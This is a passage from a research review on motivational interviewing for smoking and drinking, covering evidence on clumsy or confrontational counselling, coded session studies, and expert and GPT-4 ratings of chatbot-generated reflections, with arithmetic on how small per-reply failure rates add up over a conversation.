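If a bad session merely fails to help, the client misses only the benefit of a good one. That benefit is perhaps 0.2 standard deviations over the following months for drinkers and drug users, and may be nothing for smokers. Trials of good sessions cannot rule out that a bad one leaves people worse off than no conversation at all. But if an hour or more of skilled listening helps people this little, it would be surprising if a few clumsy sentences harmed most of them by much more.

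A minority of clients could do badly even if MI helps on average. If MI helped 80% of clients by 0.3 standard deviations and set the other 20% back by 0.2, the average benefit would still be 0.2 standard deviations. The trials also include some poorly delivered MI, and Cochrane asks researchers to report the quality of the counselling so that reviewers can leave out sessions that weren't really MI.

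Differences between counsellors suggest that quality could matter a good deal. *Therapist Effects in Addiction Treatment*, a summary of Miller's research, compares a self-help book with the nine counsellors whose empathy predicted their clients' drinking. About 60% of the drinkers who took the book home did well. The counsellors' success rates ranged from 25% to 100%. Five did better than the book, one did the same and three did worse. Their caseloads were small, so a counsellor with a low success rate may have been unlucky with a few clients.

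Valle's 1981 study, which White and Miller also describe, randomly assigned clients with alcohol problems to counsellors with different levels of skill in client-centred counselling. After six months, 20% of the least skilled counsellors' clients had relapsed, compared with 5% of the most skilled counsellors' clients. After two years the figures were 38% and 18%, a gap of roughly 0.6 standard deviations, larger than any in Cochrane's table. The study didn't randomise how the counsellors spoke, so the least skilled ones may also have been worse at other parts of the job. Their clients may still have done better than they would have with no counsellor.

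Studies like this are probably as close as anyone will get to directly testing the effects of bad counselling by humans. *Alcohol Treatment Matrix cell B4*, an annotated guide to research on alcohol therapists, points out that it would be unethical to assign troubled people to hostile or incompetent counsellors as an experiment. A short conversation with a deliberately confrontational chatbot may be easier to justify, and researchers have since tried this.

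### When firmness does no worse

Many comparisons find that a firmer style works about as well as a gentler one. In *Motivational versus confrontational interviewing*, Schneider, Casey and Kohn (2000) followed 89 people with substance problems who had been assessed at employee assistance programmes, the counselling services that employers provide for staff. Across 14 sites, some clients had a confrontational interview and others a motivational one. Three and nine months later, both groups had improved by similar amounts on every measure of substance use and were equally likely to have followed their treatment plans.

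This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers did not assign people at random, and only about half of the 176 eligible clients agreed to take part, so the study may have missed people whom confrontation had driven away. It also had no untreated group, and people whose employer's service is dealing with their drinking may drink less however the counsellor talks to them.

Cochrane's comparison with usual treatment is more persuasive. In those trials, usual treatment meant telling people their screening results, advising them to stop and giving them something to read. Motivational interviewing (MI) hardly improved on this. Straight after treatment it did slightly worse, though the reviewers had very little confidence in the five studies behind that result. If ordinary advice to stop set many people back, MI should have done clearly better. This counts against the idea that a chatbot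 does serious harm whenever it gives advice without permission.

It is also unclear whether the techniques specific to MI are what helps clients. *Alcohol Treatment Matrix cell B4* describes a 2012 trial that gave heavy drinkers four sessions of either MI or plain reflective listening, with no steering towards change. The steering in MI added no benefit and may have made outcomes slightly worse, although a similar trial in 2001 had found the opposite. In *Motivational interviewing in drug abuse services* (2003), a single session of MI had no effect on drug use among 208 patients entering treatment. This was the trial whose manual hurried every client towards a change plan, so the result may be due more to planning too early than to MI itself.

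Unwelcome facts can also help if they are presented calmly. White and Miller cite research in which heavy drinkers drank less after receiving a letter that compared their drinking with the norm, without meeting anyone. They also discuss a Romanian trial by Mihai and colleagues, in which patients watched videotapes of their own delirium tremens (the confusion and shaking of severe alcohol withdrawal) while someone explained the symptoms. Fewer of them relapsed than in the control group, the opposite of what earlier videotape trials had suggested. The researcher who gave the treatment also collected the results and knew who had received it, so the trial needs repeating. White and Miller conclude that facing a hard truth is a reasonable goal for therapy, but that trying to force it fails.

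Some clients may want firmness. According to a 2006 review summarised in the *Matrix*, a therapist's directiveness has one of the strongest and most consistent influences on outcomes, but the right amount depends on the client. People who react against direction do better when they lead, while others do better when the therapist leads. A trial that mixes both kinds of client could therefore find no difference between a firm style and a gentle one, even if each style was wrong for half the people who received it.

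## What recordings of counselling sessions show

Experiments on counselling style are few and small, but researchers have recorded and coded sessions with several thousand other clients. The recordings show what counsellors said and how clients answered, and many of the studies also followed up with clients months later. Researchers did not randomly assign clients to hear clumsy replies, so these studies cannot prove that a reply caused what followed. They are still the largest body of evidence on how clients respond to particular kinds of statement.

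### How coders turn talk into numbers

In *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV*, Hogan, Catley and colleagues (2020) listened to each whole session and rated the therapist on general qualities such as empathy, then coded each statement with the MISC. They had 25 possible codes for therapist statements and classed client statements as change talk, sustain talk or neither. Sessions contained an average of 46 statements of change talk and 16 of sustain talk.

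Two coders agreed about 97% of the time on whether a statement was sustain talk, but this figure overstates their reliability because most statements obviously aren't sustain talk. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.65. Errors of this size tend to make real links between what therapists and clients say look weaker, so the true links may be somewhat stronger than the published ones.

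Researchers can then compare totals, for example by checking whether sessions with more confrontation also contain more sustain talk. In sequential analysis, they instead use the order of the statements to estimate how likely each kind of client reply is immediately after each kind of therapist statement.

*The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability* (Gosens, de Jonge and colleagues, 2026) analysed 35 sessions with four people in treatment for alcohol or cannabis use. Therapists reflected a client's arguments against changing 409 times, and the client responded with more such arguments, known as sustain talk, 125 times (31%). Sustain talk followed about 5% of the therapists' other statements. The odds of sustain talk were therefore about eight times as high after these reflections (0.44 versus 0.055). This calculation treats the 409 reflections as independent,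 although they all come from sessions with the same four people.

### What goes with what across whole sessions

*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) is the largest summary of this research. It pools 36 studies, described in 58 reports, with 3,025 participants. Most of the studies concerned alcohol or other drugs, and three quarters of the samples were people not seeking treatment. In the table, a positive correlation with clients' later behaviour means more drinking, drug use or other risk-taking.

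| What the researchers compared | Correlation | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| MI-consistent statements and change talk | 0.55 | 0.49 to 0.60 |
| MI-consistent statements and sustain talk | 0.40 | 0.32 to 0.48 |
| MI-inconsistent statements and sustain talk | 0.16 | 0.08 to 0.24 |
| Change talk and later risk behaviour | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Sustain talk and later risk behaviour | 0.19 | 0.15 to 0.24 |
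| Change talk as a share of both kinds, and later risk behaviour | −0.16 | −0.22 to −0.10 |

Two of these results fit the fear that a bad reply sets people back. Therapists who more often confronted clients, warned them or gave unrequested advice heard more sustain talk, and clients who used more of it did worse later. *The Technical Hypothesis of Motivational Interviewing*, a 2014 analysis of 12 studies by many of the same researchers, had already found that sustain talk predicted worse outcomes, while change talk alone did not predict outcomes.

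But good counselling was also correlated with more sustain talk, and more strongly than bad counselling was. This is partly because longer sessions contain more of every kind of statement. In Kahler's 2016 study of 90 drinkers, which the meta-analysis includes, MI-inconsistent statements correlated almost as closely with change talk (0.35) as with sustain talk (0.38). Magill and colleagues don't think length explains all of it, since a counsellor who explores ambivalence will hear both sides. A chatbot that draws out some sustain talk may therefore be working as it should.

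Using proportions removes much of the problem with length, and the correlations are then small. The share of a therapist's statements that were MI-consistent correlated at 0.11 with the share of change talk. For the share of reflections that were complex, the correlation was only 0.05. If complex reflections add so little, having a chatbot guess at feelings is less useful than the theory suggests, and there is less reason to risk a wrong guess.

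The links to outcome are modest too. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.19 means that about 56% of clients with above-average sustain talk would have a worse-than-average outcome, compared with 44% of the rest. If the links from MI-inconsistent statements to sustain talk and from sustain talk to outcome were entirely causal, and such statements did harm only through sustain talk, their correlation with later behaviour would be about 0.16 × 0.19 = 0.03. That would account for about 0.1% of the variation in outcomes.

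A serious weakness of that estimate is that therapists in these trials had training and supervision, so they rarely confronted anyone. The data only range from very few bad statements to slightly more, and a chatbot that confronts a client in every second reply would be far outside that range.

Some kinds of sustain talk may also matter more than others. Magill, Bernstein and Hoadley (2019), in *Do what you say and say what you are going to do*, concluded that some subtypes of change talk and sustain talk predict addiction outcomes better than others. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* describes a study by Baer and colleagues of 54 sessions with homeless adolescents who drank or used drugs. The adolescents said they didn't want to change, or couldn't, only about once every eight minutes, but these statements strongly predicted fewer days of abstinence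 one and three months later. If this holds more widely, a discouraging reply that gets someone to say "I couldn't do it" is more worrying than one that gets them to say they enjoy smoking.

### Reflections that point the wrong way

*Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* provides the closest human parallel to a chatbot that reflects the case for smoking. Its 14 patients had schizophrenia, not addictions, and the goal was for them to keep taking antipsychotic medication. Across 66 sessions, reflections towards not taking the medication drew sustain talk 67% of the time and change talk 5% of the time. Reflections towards taking it drew change talk 74% of the time and sustain talk 2% of the time.

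Dobber, Snaterse and colleagues (2021) repeated the analysis in *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Smoking Cessation*. Over three to four months, four coaches telephoned 24 heart patients who smoked or had just quit. The table compares these two studies with the one by Gosens and colleagues. The first figure in each cell is the chance that the next thing the client says is sustain talk, and the second is the chance that it is change talk.

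| What the clinician has just said | Schizophrenia, medication | Heart disease, smoking | Alcohol or cannabis treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection towards the old behaviour | 67% / 5% | 58% / 16% | 31% / 7% |
| Reflection towards change | 2% / 74% | 5% / 76% | 2% / 37% |
| MI-inconsistent statement | 4% / 7% | 7% / 37% | 6% / 8% |

In all three groups, what clients say next follows the direction of the reflection, so this pattern probably doesn't depend on schizophrenia.

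Some of this effect is just clients agreeing with an accurate summary, rather than talking themselves into smoking. In one example from Gosens and colleagues, the therapist says on the client's behalf that she wants to stop completely, the client answers "Yes", and coders count the "Yes" as a desire to change. A "Yes" to a reflection about the pleasures of cannabis would presumably count as sustain talk.

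Therapists mostly reflect the case for smoking when the client has just made it, and the client may well keep arguing for it however the therapist replies. The percentages in the table are not adjusted for what the client said before the reflection. A fairer test would compare different replies to the same sustain talk.

Coders also record whether a reflection favours change or continued use, but not whether it is accurate. Most of these therapists presumably repeated something the client really thought, so a chatbot that reverses the client's meaning is making a different mistake. The therapists' reflections are more comparable to those of a chatbot that accurately reflects the reasons for smoking but leaves out the reasons to stop.

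A reflection that is followed by sustain talk can still be good practice. One of the heart patients thought of cigarettes as "a pal" who helped her through stress. Her coach answered, "You had those moments together", and she agreed. A coder would probably count her answer as sustain talk, but Dobber and colleagues present the exchange as an example of good MI. The coach then explained what nicotine does to blood vessels and stressed that the decision was the patient's. After that, the patient said that smoking had been "a friend in my mind, but not for my body". An analysis that looks only at the next statement misses this later shift, so it can't distinguish a reflection that helps the client move towards change from one that doesn't.

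More surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that MI-inconsistent statements were not followed by unusual amounts of sustain talk in either of the groups with substance problems. Sustain talk made up about 16% of everything the heart patients said, but only 7% of their replies to these statements. Gosens and colleagues observed six such replies where they expected six by chance.

This may be because the category mixes confrontation with milder things, such as giving an opinion, or because people who feel pushed say "hm" and argue later, or stop talking. The alcohol and cannabis sessions also contained only 100 MI-inconsistent statements. The plausible range for the odds ratio runs from 0.43 to 2.26, so these statements could have more than doubled the odds of sustain talk. Still, if confrontation reliably made clients argue back at once, there should have been some sign of it after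 the 216 MI-inconsistent statements to heart patients.

### Which came first, the resistance or the confrontation?

As with Miller's correlation between confrontation and later drinking, counsellors may simply have confronted the clients who were least likely to change. The schizophrenia study provides direct evidence that this happens, since therapists tended to argue for medication especially when patients said they planned to stop taking it. One patient's sustain talk came both before and after the arguing. He said he would stop once he had a job. When the therapist brought up his mother's opinion and asked whether stopping would cause him problems later, he replied that nobody could say anything about it once he had his own home.

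In Hogan and colleagues' study of patients with HIV, more statements consistent with motivational interviewing went with a smaller share of change talk, and neither predicted whether patients took their medication on time. It seems more likely that therapists worked harder with reluctant patients, a possibility Hogan and colleagues also raise, than that good technique backfired. If so, patients' reluctance could also make bad technique look harmful.

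It helps somewhat to measure the counsellor's skill first, then the client's statements, then the drinking. Singla, Hollon and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials*, studied 50 men in Goa, India, who drank harmfully and received counselling from lay people. One group of raters scored the counsellor's skill in the first session. Another group counted the men's statements for and against change in the second, and interviewers asked about their drinking three months after the men joined the trial. Better general skills, such as warmth and empathy, were associated with fewer statements against change in the next session, and fewer such statements were associated with less drinking. Better specific skills, which included avoiding confrontation, were directly associated with less drinking. Statements for change again did not predict drinking.

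A man's statements in the second session can't have affected how his counsellor behaved in the first. But hostility on his part could have made the counsellor look less skilled in the first session, and also led him to argue in the second and keep drinking. The researchers adjusted for how severe each man's drinking problem was at the start, which is not the same as how much he wanted to change. They also used a lenient threshold for statistical significance. They estimated that the effect of counsellors' general skills on drinking, through men's statements against change, was 24.5 grams of alcohol a day. This is more than the 20 grams a day that the men were drinking on average by then, so the size of the estimate can't be taken literally.

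Randomised experiments, such as the one by Miller, Benefield and Tonigan, show that counsellors influence clients' resistance. Most likely, confrontation and resistance each increase the other, so the correlations in recordings overstate the harm that confrontation does, though it is hard to say by how much.

Chatbot researchers will face the same problem if they simply compare users who received poor reflections with users who didn't, because unclear or hostile messages may produce worse replies. They have an advantage over researchers who study counsellors, though, because a language model generates its words partly at random and can give both a good reply and a poor one to the same message. Comparing users whose replies differed only by chance would remove the effect of differences between the users themselves.

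### A programme that could not lose patience

Down Your Drink, a British web programme for drinkers, asked questions, and people typed their answers. It had no counsellor and made no reflections. *Engagement With Motivational Interviewing and Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Components* analyses the answers of 410 people who used it and reported their drinking three months later. The programme could not respond to a resistant user by arguing, which removes that part of the reverse-causation problem.

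Users typed about three times as much change talk as sustain talk, and their average weekly drinking fell from 55 units to 37 (a British unit is 8 grams of alcohol). In the main analysis, each additional ten percentage points in the share of change talk was associated with 1.7 fewer units a week. However, a few people drank extremely large amounts, and the link was not significant in either of the two models that the researchers fitted to account for this.

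The programme also asked users to list what they liked about drinking, and more than 80% did. If listing what they like about drinking encourages people to drink, those who listed more should have drunk more afterwards. Each extra item was associated with 1.6 more units a week, but the plausible range runs from 0.5 fewer to 3.7 more. This is weak evidence of harm at most. People who listed more may already have liked drinking more. More than half of the people assigned to the programme also didn't report their drinking at three months, so anyone the programme put off may be missing from the data.

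### Does low empathy do harm?

Miller had found that counsellors' empathy predicted their clients' drinking. This led him and Moyers to ask, in the review *Is Low Therapist Empathy Toxic?* (Moyers and Miller, 2013), whether some counsellors make people worse. They concluded that unempathic and confrontational counselling is associated with more dropout, more relapse and less change, and recommended hiring addiction counsellors partly for their ability to listen. In COMBINE, a large American trial of treatments for alcohol dependence, Moyers and colleagues (2016) later found that more empathy was associated with less drinking by the end of treatment.

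The meta-analysis by Magill and colleagues found no such link. Across 21 sets of results, the correlation between empathy and later behaviour was −0.04. But the therapists in these studies scored 4.3 out of 5 for empathy on average, and hardly any study had therapists who were merely average. Data from good counsellors can't settle a question about the worst ones, and Magill and colleagues recommend studying ordinary clinics.

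Empathy may also change how a client takes a blunt remark. Moyers, Miller and Hendrickson (2005) analysed 103 sessions with drinkers and suggested that a therapist's interpersonal skill may alter the effect of MI-inconsistent statements, making them less damaging when the client likes the therapist. Sessions with more of these statements still tended to have more sustain talk (a correlation of 0.31).

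Magill and colleagues looked for the same pattern across studies. The link between MI-inconsistent statements and sustain talk was 0.24 where empathy was lower and 0.14 where it was higher. This fits the idea that goodwill softens blunt remarks, but only two studies were in the lower-empathy group. When they used a broader rating of the therapist's collaborative attitude, the link was stronger where the rating was higher. If goodwill does soften blunt remarks, a chatbot that makes one in its first reply has not had time to build goodwill with the user.

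### How many people get worse after ordinary treatment

Any count of chatbot users who end up worse off should be compared with the figure for treatment by people. In *Iatrogenic effects of psychosocial interventions for substance use disorders*, Moos (2005) estimated that between 7% and 15% of people who receive psychological or social treatment for a substance problem are worse off afterwards. The likely risk factors included confrontation, criticism and a poor bond with the therapist, but also being young, being unmarried and having more severe problems to begin with.

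Addictions get better and worse on their own, so treatment is not necessarily to blame when patients are worse off afterwards. Four of the heart patients whom Dobber and colleagues studied had already stopped smoking when the coaching began. Urine tests a year after they joined the trial gave results for three of them and showed that one was smoking again. Nobody could blame the coaching for that without knowing how many similar patients relapse without coaching. Likewise, it would take a comparison with an untreated group to show how much of the deterioration in Moos's range was caused by treatment.

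For chatbots, the range is most useful for judging whether a raw count of people who got worse is cause for alarm. If 10 in every 100 people were smoking more some months after talking to a chatbot, that would be no worse than after treatment by people. But the range is a poor yardstick for a drop in confidence straight after a chat, because a confidence rating can fall by a point without any change in how much someone smokes.

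## Expert ratings of generated reflections

To measure how often a chatbot writes something a counsellor shouldn't say, researchers generate reflections in bulk and have people who know motivational interviewing rate them. The share these raters accept, called the hit rate, rose from about half in 2022 to nearly all in the best results of 2024. Much of the rise is real, but hit rates also depend heavily on who does the rating, and they don't distinguish clumsy reflections from damaging ones.

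### Hit rates from GPT-2 to GPT-4

Some of the earliest figures come from a University of Toronto master's thesis, *Automatic Generation and Detection of Motivational-Interviewing-Style Reflections for Smoking Cessation Therapeutic Conversations* (Ahmed, 2022). Ahmed gave language models a question about smoking and a smoker's answer, and had them write the reflection. With a few example reflections in the prompt, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced an acceptable reflection 54% of the time, and its much larger successor, GPT-3, did so 89% of the time. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on motivational interviewing conversations raised its rate to 80%.

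The table compares these results with later ones from the same university. The last column shows which true hit rates are compatible with each count.

| Generator | Accepted | Hit rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, examples in the prompt (2022) | 54 of 100 | 54% | 44% to 63% |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned (2022) | 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| GPT-3, examples in the prompt (2022) | 89 of 100 | 89% | 81% to 94% |
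| MIBot's first generator (2023) | 25 of 33 | 76% | 59% to 87% |
| MIBot's second generator (2023) | 166 of 301 | 55% | 50% to 61% |
| GPT-2 XL, trained on GPT-4's reflections (2024) | 112 of 122 | 92% | 86% to 95% |
| GPT-4, simple reflections (2024) | 61 of 61 | 100% | 95% to 100% |
| GPT-4, complex reflections (2024) | 61 of 61 | 100% | 95% to 100% |
| GPT-4, drawing on earlier answers (2024) | 132 of 150 | 88% | 82% to 92% |

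Both MIBot generators were also versions of GPT-2 XL, so five of the nine rows describe the same underlying model, with hit rates from 54% to 92%. Better training examples explain some of that spread, and differences in rating explain some too, as the two MIBot rows show. In 2023, Brown and colleagues had a single person with MI training judge the first generator. For the second, they used several raters and a decision tree that set out when to accept a reflection. The hit rate fell from 76% to 55%, although the researchers considered the second generator much better. They attributed the fall to the stricter rating. If they are right, a change of raters can affect the hit rate more than a change of model, and the two hit rates are little help in judging which generator was safer.

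The perfect scores for GPT-4 come from the 2024 paper by Brown and colleagues that also contains the warning about harm. The five raters had an average age of 23, had read Miller and Rollnick's textbook and had taken some coursework. Three of them voted on each reflection, and the majority decided. They had a basic understanding of MI but were not experienced counsellors, who might have been stricter. The raters also classed about eight of the 61 "complex" reflections as simple, which means those reflections contained no guess that could be wrong.

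A perfect score on a small sample doesn't rule out failures. If GPT-4 failed 5% of the time, it would still produce 61 reflections without a failure about once in 23 attempts (0.95⁶¹ = 0.044). At the usual 95% confidence level, the true failure rate for either type of reflection could therefore be as high as about 5%. Pooling the two types lowers this limit to 2.4%, but only if GPT-4 fails equally often at both.

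### Telling a quitter that they want to smoke

The early MIBot's most common error was reversing a smoker's stated wish to quit. Ahmed describes a similar problem, with the poor reflections either off-topic or working against the aim of the therapy.

A small language model can easily make this mistake, because swapping "quit" for "keep" still gives a fluent sentence about the right subject. Raters should catch the error easily, since they only need to compare the reflection with the answer above it.

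Brown and colleagues do not say how common the reversals were. Raters rejected 135 of the second generator's 301 reflections, but any number of these could have been reversals, rather than reflections with awkward grammar or unwanted questions. The proportion matters for judging harm, because a smoker would probably ignore bad grammar but might not ignore being told that they don't want to quit.

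People checked 122 reflections from GPT-4 and none failed, so reversals must have become rare by then, at least when clients were answering MIBot's short, direct questions. A model has more chances to misjudge whether a client leans toward quitting when the client writes something like "I'd quit tomorrow if it weren't for my husband."

### Experts agree less as the models improve

*Are Experts Needed?* (Wu, Balloccu and colleagues, 2023) compared nine MI experts, mostly from an international network of trainers, with nine people who had no experience of MI. Both groups read extracts, averaging 14 turns, from real counselling sessions on topics such as smoking and drinking. Each extract was followed by several possible reflections, and raters weren't told which one came from the therapist and which came from a model. They judged only whether each reflection was coherent and consistent with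 the conversation, a lower standard than good MI.

The raters assessed reflections from GPT-2 in the first stage and from GPT-3 in the second. Both stages included the same 15 therapist reflections. The table gives the percentage of ratings that were "coherent".

| Who wrote the reflection, and who rated it | GPT-2 stage | GPT-3 stage |
|---|---|---|
| Model, rated by experts | 38% | 82% |
| Model, rated by laypeople | 41% | 65% |
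| Therapist, rated by experts | 82% | 73% |
| Therapist, rated by laypeople | 84% | 60% |

The therapists' scores provide a baseline that most hit rates lack. Experts called 18% of real therapists' reflections incoherent in the first stage and 27% in the second, so a rejection rate of 10% or 20% for a chatbot is not obviously worse than ordinary practice. But transcribed speech looks bad on the page. When a teenager complained that his or her mother had found a stash of drugs, the therapist answered with "it's– that's– it's your stuff", which an expert marked as malformed. All six raters accepted GPT-3's version, "It sounds like you're really upset with her because she invaded your privacy". The study included only 15 therapist reflections, too few to show that GPT-3 was better than the therapists.

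The therapists' reflections also scored lower when the same reflections were shown among better-written text. The drop was significant for laypeople but not for experts. Raters apparently judge a reflection partly by comparison with the text around it, so a hit rate depends on what else is being rated.

Experts also agreed less about which reflections were bad. When at least one expert called a GPT-2 reflection incoherent, a majority agreed 75% of the time, compared with 25% for GPT-3. When an expert thought a GPT-3 reflection contradicted the conversation, a majority agreed only 30% of the time. The correlation between experts' and laypeople's scores fell from 0.74 to 0.44. The most likely explanation is that a weak model makes obvious mistakes, and without those, raters are left with borderline cases on which they disagree.

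Some of the disagreement may come from the rating rules. Wu and colleagues gave raters an error category for reflections that are on topic but contain something the conversation cannot verify. Every complex reflection contains something unverifiable, because it adds a guess. An expert who expects counsellors to guess will accept it, while someone checking for consistency may mark it as an error.

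Kumar and colleagues had the same difficulty with GPT-4. They took 50 past MIBot conversations and had the model write 150 reflections, each linking the smoker's latest answer to something said earlier. Three raters accepted 93%, 84% and 88% of them. Any two raters agreed on 80% to 88% of the reflections, but Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only between 0.16 and 0.36.

The first two raters' figures show why. They accepted 93% and 84% of the reflections, so they would have agreed about 79% of the time by chance (0.93 × 0.84 + 0.07 × 0.16). They actually agreed 84% of the time. The figures imply that of the roughly 30 reflections at least one of them rejected, both rejected only five or six. Kumar and colleagues argue that percentage agreement is the fairer measure when nearly everything is good. That seems right for estimating overall quality, but anyone who wants to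 know which reflections might do harm would get a different list from each rater.

To pass, as 88% did, a reflection had to refer to the smoker's latest answer, bring in an earlier one and infer something new from the two. A harmless rephrasing would fail, so the 12% that failed were not necessarily dangerous. A reflection that inferred something shaming could pass, because the scale had no item for tone.

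### A language model as the judge

Reading reflections is slow, so researchers increasingly have a language model rate them. In 2024, Brown and colleagues had GPT-4 apply their six criteria to the same 610 reflections that their human raters judged. The reflections came from GPT-4 itself and from four sizes of GPT-2 trained on its output. On whether a reflection followed MI, the kappa between GPT-4 and the human majority was 0.54 overall, 0.67 for simple reflections, and 0.43 for complex ones. The figure of 0.66 in the paper's abstract is for a different task, telling simple reflections from complex ones.

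The paper also reports that people had accepted 96.7% of the reflections that GPT-4 accepted, and that GPT-4 accepted 93.5% of those that people did. These figures are high mostly because people accepted more than nine in ten reflections. Combined with the number that people rejected, they imply that GPT-4 accepted about 18 of the roughly 50 poor reflections, or around a third. It also rejected about 37 reflections that people had accepted, so only about half of its rejections were correct.

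That makes GPT-4 a reasonable tool for comparing generators, since false alarms and misses partly cancel out in a large sample. It is much less suited to deciding whether a particular smoker should see a particular sentence, and it is weakest on complex reflections, where a wrong guess about someone's feelings is most likely. Its agreement with the human majority was higher than the agreement between Kumar and colleagues' human raters, but the two tasks were different, and the majority rating of three people is more consistent than one person's rating.

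A model used to rate reflections may also miss the kinds of errors made by the model that wrote them. If GPT-4 generated a reflection guessing that a smoker who hid the habit from family felt guilty, it may well rate the same guess as plausible.

### How small failure rates add up

GPT-4 judged 1,201 simple and 1,201 complex reflections of its own, a much larger sample than people reviewed. It rejected about 1% of the simple ones and 2% of the complex ones. Given GPT-4's accuracy as a judge, the true rates could be somewhat higher or lower, but 2% is a reasonable working estimate and is consistent with human reviewers having rejected none in their smaller sample.

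If each reply has a 2% chance of being poor and errors are independent, a conversation of 20 replies has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of containing at least one poor reply. That chance would be 18% at a failure rate of 1% and 64% at 5%. The spoken counselling sessions recorded for *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* were longer, with a median of about 64 therapist turns, many of them only a few words. A chatbot that took 64 turns at a 2% failure rate would have a 73% chance of giving at least one poor reply.

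Poor replies probably cluster in certain conversations. A client who is sarcastic or writes in fragments may confuse the model repeatedly, and a mistake that stays in the model's context may lead to more. If 2% of replies are poor, a 20-reply conversation contains 0.4 poor replies on average, whether or not they cluster. If errors are independent, about a third of conversations have a poor reply, and few have more than one. If errors come in groups of four, only a tenth of conversations have any, but each of those has four. Grouped errors may be worse for clients, because resistance in the style-switching experiments faded once the confrontation stopped, which suggests that a single poor reply may do only brief harm.

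To keep the chance of at least one poor reply in a 20-reply conversation below 5%, a chatbot could fail on at most about 0.26% of replies. Showing this with 95% confidence would take nearly 1,200 reflections without a failure, roughly ten times the number of GPT-4 reflections that people checked in the 2024 study. The standard may also be unreasonable, because human counsellors misread clients too and nobody expects them to get through 20 reflections without a mistake.

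### Models from 2025, and drugs other than tobacco

The largest set of ratings for newer models comes from an addiction unit in Bengaluru, India. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* tested ten models available in May 2025, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-3 and several that anyone can download. Its 96 conversations about alcohol or tobacco were based on training videos and memories of real clients. Each model wrote its own version of nearly every therapist reply.

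An addiction psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist learned to code the results with the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity manual, which is related to the MISC but scores only the therapist, using counts of particular behaviours and overall ratings from 1 to 5. They recorded no MI-inconsistent behaviour, such as confrontation, by any of the ten models. The coders could recognise such behaviour, as shown by 15 transcripts of Gemini playing a deliberately directive therapist, which the researchers had included to test how well the two agreed.

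This is better evidence than 61 reflections without faults. With a median of 12 therapist turns per conversation, each model must have written around 1,000 replies. No failures in 1,000 replies would put the true rate of confrontation and similar faults below about 0.3% per reply, or below 6% for a conversation of 20 replies. These estimates apply only to models with the researchers' detailed prompt, and only to faults that the manual counts. A reply that misstated what the client felt would still count as a reflection, and probably as a complex one.

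The researchers then gave the three best models 34 real sessions with 30 patients, 14 of which concerned a drug other than alcohol or tobacco. The models again scored well, and Gemini ranked first in 26 of the 34 sessions, ahead of the psychiatrist who had conducted them. But 96% of the models' reflections were complex, compared with 39% of the psychiatrist's. The researchers call this share unnaturally high and suggest that the models' lead may be partly an artefact of the manual, which gives credit for a complex reflection but not for a well-timed "yeah". A chatbot that guesses in almost every reflection also has more chances to guess wrong.

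One patient described how his father used to drink heavily in the morning, then said that he himself never smoked or drank until he graduated and was "more into sports". The psychiatrist answered "Okay." The reply generated by the model Gemma was that this sounded like "a real commitment to your health and well-being". The reply is kind and unlikely to do harm, but it attributes a motive to him that he hadn't mentioned, when he may simply have liked sport. Adding a motive in this way earns a reflection a better rating under the manual.

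Other evaluations from 2025 gave lower ratings. The Bengaluru paper cites one in Japanese by Kiuchi and colleagues, where human experts gave GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus between 2 and 3.5 out of 5. In another, by Oster and colleagues, GPT-4o held 45-minute conversations with actors and scored 2.5 for technique and 2.7 for its relationship with the client, below the manual's thresholds for fair competence of 3 and 3.5 respectively. The Bengaluru researchers suspect that the language and simpler prompts explain the gap. It may also matter that the models in both studies had to keep a conversation going, rather than add single replies to one that other people had already made coherent.

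None of these studies gives separate ratings for opioids or gambling. Facts about smoking are familiar and seldom urgent, but a reflection that misstates a fact about opioid tolerance could be dangerous, and a study of smoking would not reveal that risk.

### Ratings without the client

In the Bengaluru study, the patient's words were fixed in advance. His next line after Gemma's reflection about a commitment to health was still his answer to "Okay". He could not object, so the study could not test whether Gemma would back down if he did. The 2024 ratings have the same limitation because they used answers that smokers had typed to an earlier chatbot. Such studies measure how often a model's first attempt looks right to a third person, but not how the model responds to "I never said that", which may matter more for harm.

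Raters can check whether a guess is plausible, but only the client knows whether it is true. If a smoker complains about the cost of cigarettes, all three raters could accept "You're worried about providing for your family" and the smoker could still find it absurd. A reflection that looks presumptuous on paper may also be exactly what the client meant. Asking the smokers to rate each reflection for accuracy would settle this, and would take little more effort than the "Did that make sense?" that MIBot already asked.

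Two other psychiatrists read the 96 written conversations in three versions, one by a human expert and two by models, and tried to tell which were human and which were AI. They were right 56% of the time, while answering "AI" every time would have scored 67%. A model's wrong guess about what a client means is likely to read as fluently as a right one, so clients cannot rely on style to spot it.

A series of acceptable replies can also add up to a poor conversation. When one smoker told MIBot that the best thing about smoking was "Stress relief", it replied, "You enjoy smoking because it helps you cope with stressful situations." This is an accurate simple reflection, and most raters would accept it. But it also repeats a reason to smoke, and the heart patients in telephone coaching answered such reflections with sustain talk more often than not. MIBot then asked what the smoker liked least,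 so the conversation covered both sides. A fully generative chatbot might instead stay on the subject of stress for ten more turns, and raters could still accept every reflection.

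## Studies in which people who smoke or drink talked to a chatbot

Several research teams have recruited people who smoke, had them talk to a chatbot for ten or twenty minutes, and asked them before and after the conversation how they felt about quitting. On average, people became somewhat keener to quit or more confident that they could. A minority became less keen or less confident, and it is hard to tell whether the chatbot contributed to this.

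### MIBot with and without reflections

Between July and November 2022, Brown and colleagues tried four versions of MIBot on 349 smokers. They recruited the smokers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept mainly those who rated their confidence in quitting at 5 or below out of 10. The simplest version asked five scripted questions and answered each reply with "Thank you." Two versions added generated reflections, the second with a better generator. The fourth used the better generator in a longer conversation, in which it also asked what else people liked and disliked about smoking.

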